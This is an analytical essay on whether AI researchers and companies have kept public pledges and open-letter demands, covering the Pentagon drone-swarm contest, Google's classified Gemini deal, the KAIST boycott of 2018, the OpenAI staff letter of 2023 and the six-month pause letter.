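Musk signed the 2015 letter, the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge. On 16 February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported, citing "people familiar with the matter", that his rocket company SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to produce voice-controlled software for swarms of autonomous drones. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and SpaceX, xAI and the Pentagon unit running the contest did not immediately answer its questions, according to the wire story in LexisNexis' *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*.

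The Pentagon announced the contest on 13 January in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offering up to $100 million in awards and giving companies twelve days to apply. It seeks software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for many unmanned vehicles at once. Companies go through a series of "sprints" and drop out if they fail one. The Pentagon promised the successful companies immediate follow-on contracts.

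The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition in five phases. It reports that, according to the Pentagon, the later phases include acquiring targets and eventually engaging them.

Press coverage has tended to judge Musk by the wrong letter. The Decoder and The News International both recalled that he had signed the 2015 letter, and Bloomberg recalled that he had once argued against making "new tools for killing people". These reports show that he changed his mind, which he was entitled to do. Tangermann quoted the 2018 promise, the only one of these statements that could make the contest a breach.

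Whether it did depends mostly on what the person in charge of the swarm decides, and the Pentagon's statements leave that unclear. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the contest's sponsors, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that person must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". But a person can understand what a weapon is doing without approving each strike. Donovan also wanted commanders to speak in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A commander could express a desired effect by telling a swarm to stop the vehicles on a certain road. If the software then chose which vehicles to hit and hit them, a person would have intervened, but it is doubtful that she would have made the final decision about anyone's death.

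The best argument that Musk broke the promise is based on how much of the work his companies took on. According to The Decoder, SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working together across the entire project. OpenAI also took part in the contest, through partners, but in a narrower role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), again citing unnamed people, reported that its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or handle targeting. A company that works on every phase of a project whose last phases involve finding and engaging targets is helping to develop a weapon. Musk runs SpaceX and xAI, and it is hard to believe that they entered the contest against his wishes. If the finished software lets drones choose and kill people without a further human decision, he has taken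 part in developing what he promised in 2018 to avoid.

In Musk's defence, every official description has a human giving orders to the swarm, and the 2018 release expressly exempted drones under human control. Bidding for a contract also differs from building a weapon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted a proposal for the same contest while it was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic evidently thought a company could enter and still insist on those limits. The only public evidence that Musk's companies are involved comes from people Bloomberg did not name.

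Nobody outside the Pentagon and the competing companies knows how the competition will turn out. On 19 November 2026 the department announced that the project had moved ahead. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who works on the military's unmanned systems, as saying that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that officials plan to publish results once the competition ends. It was meant to last six months but was still running after ten. The article names none of the companies, so SpaceX and xAI may have won a sprint, failed one or withdrawn.

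It is plausible but so far unproven that Musk has broken the pledge. That depends on whether a person has to approve each strike. The results, when they come, will probably include the winners' names but are much less likely to show this.

The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that xAI, like OpenAI, has its own agreement to supply AI models for classified work. If "support" is read broadly, that agreement could also be a breach and put Musk in the same position as Google DeepMind, regardless of the drone contest.

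### Google DeepMind and the classified contract

Conn's release lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the organisations that signed in 2018, and its head, Demis Hassabis, among the individuals. It does not mention Google itself. In the same year Google published principles for its own use of AI, in which it ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Turner quotes this passage in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay on his resignation as a research scientist at DeepMind.

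Google's principle covered more weapons than the pledge, since it also applied to weapons fired by a person, such as rifles, but it covered fewer acts, since designing and deploying are narrower than supporting. Because Google had made the rule alone, it could also change it alone, and it did so on 4 February 2025 in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance and cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. Turner recalls that Hassabis afterwards told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", and points out that this contradicts the post.

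Turner thinks that the 2025 change and the later contract both appear to violate the pledge. He is wrong about the first, at least if the pledge is read literally, because dropping a rule against weapons work is not itself weapons work. DeepMind's 2018 promise did not change, but Google no longer had a matching rule to help DeepMind keep it.

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks, while more than 600 of its employees were asking it in an open letter to refuse. Google confirmed the contract, but the full terms are classified. Most of what the public knows about them comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited a person familiar with the matter.

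Google's models are available to the Pentagon for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web quotes a clause under which the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that Google has no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions and has agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full control of its safety systems in its February deal.

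Two lawyers say the weapons clause does little. According to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, "should not be used for" only signals disapproval, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, says the clause's other half, "appropriate human oversight", does not necessarily put a person between identifying a target and giving the order to fire.

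Toh's point matters more for the 2018 promise. Even if the Pentagon treated the clause as binding and followed it exactly, it could still run Gemini in a weapon that selects and kills people while an officer supervises from a distance, as long as somebody had judged that degree of oversight appropriate. Conn's release would class that weapon as lethal and autonomous, because no person makes the final decision.

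Google defended the deal in a statement to Reuters, which Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reprints. The company called providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" a "responsible approach to supporting national security". Its spokesperson said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to The Decoder, Google's public-sector arm said the contract merely extended an agreement from the previous November.

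The defence is accurate but incomplete. OpenAI and xAI had signed classified deals too, so the terms were arguably standard, but only among companies that had agreed to such deals. Anthropic had asked for guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating it a supply-chain risk and shutting it out of federal work. That history helps Google by showing that refusing would have had serious consequences, but it also shows that refusing was possible.

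The argument that DeepMind broke its promise is that it helps build Gemini, which its parent, Google, sells to a military that has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. That military asked for $54.6 billion in its 2027 budget for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Google cannot see what anyone asks the model on a classified network, which is cut off from the internet, or what they do with the answers. It has also given up any veto and agreed to loosen the filters on request. On this argument, DeepMind supports whatever the military does with Gemini by continuing to improve it under those terms, and it has no way to exclude lethal autonomous weapons, which it promised never to support.

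DeepMind could reply that Google, not DeepMind, signed the contract, and that Google made no promise in 2018. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon has put Gemini in an autonomous weapon, and a company can hardly support a weapon that does not exist. Gemini is a general product that Google also sells to banks and schools. Google also withdrew from a project aimed squarely at weapons. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's proposal for the drone contest was among the successful ones, but that the company pulled out on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

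Google's withdrawal from the drone project is the best evidence in the company's favour, and it fits the pledge's distinction between participating and supporting fairly well. Building software to command armed drones would have been participating, while selling a general model is at most supporting. The Next Web finds this distinction unconvincing because a military with unrestricted use of Gemini on a classified network could use it to do what the drone project was meant to do. That is probably true, but nobody has reported such use.

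If the pledge forbids only knowing support, no one can show that DeepMind broke it. But Google accepted an arrangement under which DeepMind cannot find out whether it is keeping its promise, and if wilful blindness counts as knowledge, that is uncomfortably close to a breach. DeepMind's case looks the most serious of the three, because the company has confirmed the deal and only the meaning of "support" is in dispute.

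Hassabis also signed as an individual, so his record is separate from his laboratory's. He told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up, and he might say that he does more good by staying where the decisions are made. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat throughout and that the contract still contained no binding concession to the staff who objected. Hassabis may have contributed to the withdrawal from the drone contest, but there is no public report that he did. The pledge has no exception for people who take part in order to exert influence. If supplying Gemini on these terms counts as support, a signatory who directs the work is giving support, however good his reasons.

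### Jeff Dean and the duty to leave

Jeff Dean also signed in 2018. When Google was considering the contract, he was its chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, but he did not own the company or, as far as anyone has reported, negotiate the contract. Before Google signed, Alex Turner nevertheless hoped to persuade him over lunch to threaten to resign if the deal went through, "as I think his pledge demands".

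Turner thinks that a signatory who keeps building Gemini once the military can use it without restriction is supporting autonomous weapons. He also thinks that Dean was therefore obliged to use his importance to the company to stop the contract.

The first claim is arguable and depends on how broadly one reads "support". The second does not follow from it, because the signatories only promised to refrain from something. A man who has promised never to work for a tobacco company keeps his word if he leaves when his employer buys one, even if he never warned the board. Turner makes a reasonable case that threatening to leave was the most useful thing Dean could do, but the 2018 pledge did not require it.

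Turner also infers that Dean never made the threat, reasoning that the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding provisions. He calls this a guess, and the inference is weak. The Pentagon was demanding "all lawful use" from every AI supplier and had just punished one that refused, so Google's leaders could have heard a threat from Dean, regretted it and signed anyway.

Dean's public actions count in his favour. He posted against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic sued the government, he signed an amicus brief (a submission to a court by outsiders) supporting the company, although it competes with his employer, Google. Turner, who had asked him to sign, says that signing probably made things awkward for him among Google's executives.

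Google signed the contract at the end of April 2026. Turner left on 9 June, and Dean left by early August. No public evidence ties Dean's departure to the contract. Turner, who had criticised Dean for staying, has since credited him with honouring the pledge, but acknowledges that he does not know why Dean left.

A case that Dean broke the pledge would rest on the three months or so between the new contract and his departure. If working on Gemini under that contract was support, he supported autonomous weapons from the end of April until he left, and leaving ended the breach but did not undo it. Three months is not long, though, for someone in his position to try to change a policy, fail, and arrange to leave. And if the pledge covers only knowing support, he may not have broken it at all, since he had no more means than Google of knowing whether the Pentagon was using Gemini in such a weapon.

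Dean's departure is evidence that he kept his promise not to support such weapons, whatever his reason for leaving. It isn't evidence that the pledge had any effect if he had already planned to leave in 2026. Only Dean could say why he left.

Turner proposes that a signatory in this position has three honest choices: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that he no longer holds it and why, or quit. The pledge doesn't require explanations and has no procedure for withdrawing. But an explanation is more useful than a resignation to an outsider keeping a track record, because it shows how the signatory understands "support". If DeepMind published one page explaining why it believes the contract is compatible with the pledge, critics would at least know which reading they were arguing against.

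Turner's essay does not present him as a signatory, yet he did what he thought the pledge required of those who signed. This is some reason to doubt that people act because they signed.

### The signatories nobody has written about

These cases came to light because the people in them are famous or because a colleague wrote an essay. They are not a representative sample of the 5,218 signatories, so they can't show how often the others have kept their word. Famous signatories could be more likely to break the pledge than the rest, or less likely. The head of a large technology company meets generals who want to buy its products, so he has more chances to break it than a lecturer whom no arms manufacturer has ever called. But journalists also watch him more closely, which may deter him.

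Refusals are even harder to find. When Google withdrew from the drone contest, it officially told the Pentagon that it lacked "resourcing". The public knows about the ethics review only because Bloomberg saw internal records. Without those records, the withdrawal would have looked like the result of a shortage of engineers. Nothing public indicates whether the reviewers were thinking of the 2018 pledge, the old principles or the likely reaction of the staff.

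An engineer who turns down a recruiter from a weapons company leaves even less of a record, usually an email that both sides delete. Hundreds of signatories may have done this, or almost none.

Heyman, Moors and Storms could check whether signatories kept to the Elsevier boycott because journals print authors' names. Defence contractors do not publish the names of the people who write their targeting software, and governments often forbid them to. The Decoder reports that xAI has been recruiting engineers with "Secret" or "Top Secret" clearances for its work with the Pentagon. If one of them had signed the 2018 pledge, she could be clearly breaking it and legally barred from saying so.

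An auditor could still look up where each signatory now works and identify those at arms manufacturers or in the military teams of AI companies, though nobody appears to have tried. The auditor should question these people rather than accuse them, because most jobs at such firms have nothing to do with autonomous weapons. As with the chemists who published nothing, the auditor would need to separate signatories who had faced the choice of whether to work on such weapons from those who never had it.

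### The demand for laws

The other half of the 2018 text has a much better public record, because diplomats vote and make speeches under their countries' names. The main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members began formal discussions on autonomous weapons after a conference in December 2016. According to Conn, 26 countries, including China, had announced support for some type of ban by April 2018, three months before the pledge was launched. The Institute's list under the pledge has since grown to 30 countries.

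By October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution, backed by 163 states, calling for negotiations on an instrument. This is a weaker commitment than those 30 states made, since a state can favour negotiations without favouring a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of the year.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November. After an all-night session that ended early on Saturday 21 November, they agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument through a group of government experts, who will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was "still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted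 that the members had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying The Guardian, gives a darker account. Under the mandate that survived, states are to draft the text "by consensus", which lets any of the convention's 128 parties block a decision, and the result may impose no obligations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

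On this record, the researchers have not got what they asked for in 2015, 2017 or 2018, though they set no deadline for any of it. Guterres did set a deadline, and his demand has failed. The 2018 text addressed governments in general, but it would be unfair to blame them all for the failure. Around a hundred were ready to negotiate binding rules, and a few were able to block the negotiations because decisions required consensus.

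There are therefore still no laws against lethal autonomous weapons, which is the reason the signatories gave for making their pledge. The experts have until 2028, and if they produce a document without legal force, the pledge will remain a substitute for a treaty.

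## Threats to withdraw unless the addressee acts: KAIST in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

In April 2018, three months before the Future of Life Institute launched its weapons pledge, 56 AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced that they would boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading research university, until its president gave assurances about a new defence laboratory. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff told the company's board that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had just fired.

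Both letters combine a demand with a conditional pledge, in which the signatories state what they will do until the demand is met, or if it isn't. Both groups got most of what they asked for within a week, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their word.

### The boycott of KAIST

On 20 February 2018 KAIST and the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, wrote that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers were to take part. A Hanwha official said the company hoped to complete four priorities by the end of the year: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object tracking.

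Jun also mentioned missiles and armed quadcopters, but only as examples of what autonomous arms might be. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, and other reports wrongly described them as the centre's own projects. The signatories of the boycott letter did not make this mistake. They quoted Jun's sentence about the global competition, and the centre's four actual priorities gave them some reason to worry, because one was object tracking, which a weapon that chooses its own targets must be able to do.

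Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, organised the letter, but he first approached KAIST privately. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, told Hsu in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh had written to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, and that as far as Russell knew, Shin had not replied. On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of advocacy groups, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister asking her to explain the centre's purpose, and Shin received a copy. After two weeks Walsh proposed a boycott.

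*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints the open letter. The signatories declare that "we will boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gives assurances "that the Center will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They promise, for example, not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects.

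An outsider could fairly easily check whether the signatories kept this promise. There are only 56 of them, all listed with their universities. Joint research produces papers that name their authors, and seminar programmes usually list visiting speakers.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, as Crowder (2018) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He had a point about fairness, but the boycott put pressure on KAIST because it covered the whole university. According to the background notes that Walsh published with the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), KAIST had 60 professors working in AI. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with Hanwha but would still have lost foreign collaborators. The signatories risked less, because none of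 them worked in South Korea and probably few needed KAIST for their own research.

Shin replied within hours. Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), published on 4 April, the same day as the letter, reports that he was "saddened" by the threat and said KAIST had no intention of working on lethal autonomous weapons.

Walsh first said that this left "some questions unanswered". People had told him that the centre was running four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. These were probably the four priorities that Hanwha had listed, in which case the disagreement was over what to call them. He also distrusted Hanwha because of its links to cluster munitions, which are banned by an international convention that South Korea has not joined. A Hanwha Systems spokesman answered that its parent company made the munitions (Park,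 2018, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*).

A day later Walsh told CNN that he still had "a few question marks" but that KAIST had broadly responded appropriately. He consulted the other signatories, and they called off the boycott on 9 April, the day UN talks on autonomous weapons resumed in Geneva. Walsh said in Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) that they would "once again visit and host researchers from KAIST".

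It is debatable whether the boycott ever happened. Times Higher Education called it "threatened", while Conn reported that it had "ended". If the letter is read literally, the boycott began on publication and ended as soon as Shin gave the assurances, perhaps the same afternoon. The letter leaves unclear who decides whether an assurance is good enough, and Walsh evidently thought the signatories decide. Either way, the boycott lasted five days at most, and no report mentions a cancelled visit.

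### What Shin's assurances were worth

Most of Shin's reply described intentions, a weakness it shared with the Göttingen physicists' declaration. He said that KAIST "does not have any intention" to develop such weapons and that the centre "does not intend" to either. But he also promised that KAIST "will not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity", including work on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". This promise used the signatories' own terms and covered the whole university, although they had asked only about the centre.

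The signatories had demanded assurances, though, which KAIST's president could give without changing anything in the laboratory. Park reports that KAIST said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. Hsu's headline that the boycott terminated the project is therefore wrong. Russell was more realistic: "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for."

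KAIST denied that it had ever planned autonomous weapons. If so, the boycott obtained a useful public statement but did not change any research. The evidence is mixed. KAIST's own announcement of the centre, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted in its letter, listed "AI-based command and decision systems" and "AI-based smart object tracking and recognition technology". In April, after KAIST had taken the announcement off its website, Shin described the centre's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, leaving out the two items closest to targeting. He may only have been giving examples, and tracking an object is very different from shooting at it. Most likely, KAIST had agreed to build components for military systems and had not thought much about how a customer would use them.

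According to Russell, many signatories wanted to "keep an eye on the work done at KAIST". Nobody seems to have organised this. Two years later the Dutch peace organisation PAX used KAIST as its main example of successful academic pressure. Its report, *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), repeated Shin's assurances but described no check of the university's research. It did record that KAIST set up an ethics subcommittee in June 2018 and then adopted a code under which AI "in any events should not injure people". Taken literally, that would rule out using KAIST's AI in almost any weapon, which is far more than Shin had promised.

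In mid-2026, the Korean news site OhmyNews published *전 세계 50여 명 연구자들의 카이스트 보이콧, 약속은 지켜졌나*, whose title asks whether the promise was kept. The article concludes that KAIST has neither kept nor broken it. It argues that nobody defined "meaningful" control, so a developer could let software do everything up to the final button press and still claim that a human was in charge. "Neither kept nor broken" goes a little too far, since a promise to refrain is kept until someone breaks it. But the article is right that KAIST could defend almost any project under such a vague limit.

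Since 2018, KAIST has taken on many defence-related projects that it could have been asked to justify. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed a three-year AI research agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI, according to Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In 2023 a KAIST team began developing very small military drones with a budget of 12.95 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones*, and another Hanwha company opened a laboratory on campus for driverless military vehicles. In July 2025 KAIST agreed to set up a Defense Autonomous Systems Research Center with LIG Nex1, another arms maker, according to Asia Economy's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*. The government has funded three further defence centres at KAIST, including one working on guidance for intercepting ballistic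 missiles, according to OhmyNews. KAIST is also due to support a government hub for military uses of agentic AI, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026).

None of this is an obvious breach. The driverless vehicles, for example, are meant to reach a destination over rough ground while an enemy jams their signals, which does not involve choosing whom to kill. Walsh never objected to all military AI, and called clearing minefields "a perfect job for a robot". An auditor would have to find out which decisions people still make in each project, and that information is mostly in contracts that outsiders cannot read.

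If an auditor did find a breach, the signatories would have no duty to resume the boycott, because they had promised to stay away only until Shin gave his word. They could have demanded a clause in the Hanwha contract forbidding the use of the technology in lethal autonomous weapons, and then asked to see it. Beck and colleagues recommend such clauses in universities' contracts with arms producers, and also recommend that an ethics committee assess each new project.

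### The OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. Brockman then quit. The staff's letter came out the following Monday with about 500 signatures. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

In the letter's best-known sentence, quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signatories say they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary, which Altman and Brockman were to run. They add, in a line quoted by Fortune (2023), "We will take this step imminently unless all current board members resign". They also wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated and two new lead independent directors appointed, suggesting Bret Taylor and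 Will Hurd.

The OpenAI signatories could easily have left. Microsoft had committed on the Sunday to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join, and the signatories mentioned this in the letter. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

OpenAI's employees had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and according to another article in Fortune (2023), the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. Employees would probably have lost that money whether they left or stayed on under the old board. Only Altman's return would save the sale, so even an employee with no opinion about the board's conduct had a strong financial reason to sign.

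At first the directors held out and were "prepared to test employees’ willingness to quit", according to a Financial Times report, carried by The Irish Times, that cited a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations. One of the four directors, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had signed the letter after apologising for his part in the firing. He was therefore demanding his own resignation, but he did not say he would resign, though he could have done so that afternoon.

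The staff stayed, and their threat was never tested, because OpenAI had agreed by 22 November to take Altman back. Taylor, one of the two people they had suggested, became chair of the board. Announcing this on 30 November, Taylor (2023) said he looked forward to working with "my board colleagues Adam and Larry", meaning Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired Altman, and the economist Larry Summers.

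The board never fully met the staff's condition. The staff had written that they would leave unless "all" the current directors resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. Strictly, they should then have gone to Microsoft, but it would be pedantic to call their staying a breach, because the 747 people had accepted a compromise that gave them the chief executive they wanted. Their real condition was evidently looser than the one they had signed, so a director who took the letter literally in November would have overestimated what it took to keep them.

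There is little evidence about whether the OpenAI signatories would have left, and it is second-hand. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, relaying Business Insider, quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, relaying the same reporting, adds that most staff did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. The pressure is believable because, if Altman returned, anyone who hadn't signed would be one of about two dozen people conspicuously missing from the list.

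However, one anonymous person who had already left OpenAI cannot speak for 747 others, and people who are bluffing sometimes follow through. With jobs waiting for them, a few dozen senior researchers might have moved in the first week, and staying would then have looked like the riskier choice to everyone else.

### "May", "will" and the untested promise

The OpenAI letter says that the signatories "may choose to resign", which commits nobody to anything, but it also says "We will take this step", which does commit them. If the board had held out for weeks, an employee who had not resigned could have cited "may", and her critics could have cited "will". The critics would have had the stronger case, because the sentence with "will" covers exactly the case in which the directors refuse to go. The KAIST letter has no such ambiguity, since its signatories wrote that they "will boycott" and will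 not visit.

A threat is less binding than an ordinary promise, even when it uses a firm "will". OpenAI's directors would hardly have complained if the staff had failed to walk out. Only colleagues who had already resigned, expecting the others to follow, would have had a grievance. The staff had not made anyone's resignation conditional on how many others resigned, so the first to leave would have risked the others staying.

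Both threats went to people who could comply, since Shin could speak for KAIST and the OpenAI directors could resign. The acts demanded were simple enough that anyone could see when they had happened. Neither letter sets a deadline, but the OpenAI staff wrote "imminently" while rivals were trying to hire them, and the KAIST signatories published days before the Geneva talks, when a quarrel over killer robots would be especially embarrassing for a South Korean university.

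The signatories' leverage also depended on what they could withhold. The Star Wars office had plenty of other applicants and could do without the physicists who refused its money, but OpenAI's board had nobody to replace the 97% of employees who signed.

When the addressee gives way at once, the signatories never have to carry out their threat. Their success is evidence that they had leverage, but it doesn't show whether they would have kept their word. The evidence of leverage is strong for OpenAI, where directors who had meant to hold out backed down within days. It is weaker for KAIST, because Shin gave up nothing that he admitted to wanting and might have issued the same denial to any newspaper that asked.

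The people who pledged to boycott Elsevier had years to break their pledge, so an audit could find some who had. The KAIST signatories would have faced the same test only if Shin had refused their demand for a year or two, long enough for a few of them to be invited to a good conference in Daejeon and have to decide whether to go.

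## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, the people who signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter asked every AI lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs would not. They did not threaten to withhold anything, whereas the researchers boycotting KAIST could withhold their visits and OpenAI's staff could withhold their labour.

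The letter is dated 22 March and reached the press a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May, and its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the number above 30,000 in September. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports over 50,000 at about the time of the May count. That higher figure may include signatures that the Institute had not yet checked.

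### What each sentence does

The letter opens with assertions, including that labs are in "an out-of-control race" to build systems nobody can reliably control. The signatories then ask four questions, including whether we should "automate away all the jobs", and state the principle that people should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Like the 2023 statement on extinction risk, this "should" is not addressed to anyone in particular. They also quote OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it may be important to get independent review before training future systems, and reply, "We agree. That point is now."

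The signatories' central demand is a six-month pause by "all AI labs". The pause should "include all key actors", and if the labs cannot arrange it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. AI developers "must" also work with policymakers on new rules and institutions. The signatories list seven: a regulator dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption AI causes.

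None of these sentences commits a signatory to stop anything. The pause signatories never wrote "we will", as the protein designers did in 2024. They came closest in the last line, "Let's enjoy a long AI summer, not rush unprepared into a fall", but that is a general appeal to humanity to be sensible. The prominent signatories include three research scientists at DeepMind, and the letter did not require them to stop work on Google's next model if Google carried on.

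As a petition, though, the letter is unusually precise. It calls for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Counted from the letter's date, the minimum period ended on 22 September 2023, so readers could check by then whether the demand had been met, unlike the 2018 call for laws against autonomous weapons, which set no deadline.

The threshold is the weak part because the letter did not define "more powerful". A lab could measure power by the computing used in training, by size or by test scores. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the computing power used to train it, so another lab could not have told whether its next training run would exceed the threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.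 He had an interest in criticizing the letter, but he was right about this. The signatories also wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not suggest who would verify it.

### False signatures, and what the real signatories wanted

Some of the first signatures were false. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the press embargo lifted, which made Altman appear to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the Institute, confirmed that both signatures were fake. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing The Guardian, reported that the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, were also listed falsely. LeCun said publicly that he did not support the letter.

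The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had shared the letter on social media too early and that pranksters had added names. It said it had improved its checks and that "all signatories that appear on top of the list are genuine". That assurance covers the famous names but doesn't establish how many of the other 27,000 or so are real. False names on a petition exaggerate its support, but they would do more damage on a pledge, because an auditor might accuse someone of breaking a promise they never made.

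For a course at MIT in the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked genuine signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

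They signed anyway because they wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who did favour a pause, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to influence governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."

About a quarter of the people contacted responded, and the paper is student work without peer review, so its proportions can't be reliably extended to 30,000 people. The interviews are still valuable because they took place when most of the six months lay ahead, so the interviewees were not yet explaining away a failure. That gives some support to Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, who said in September that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one (Albergotti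 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*).

Tegmark may well be sincere, but a petition has to be judged on what it asked for. Organisers can almost always find some aim that they achieved, and any widely reported letter "starts a conversation", even if it is ridiculed. The interviews also make a signature weaker evidence of what the signer wanted. It would be unwise, for example, to infer from Vardi's signature that he wanted labs to stop for six months.

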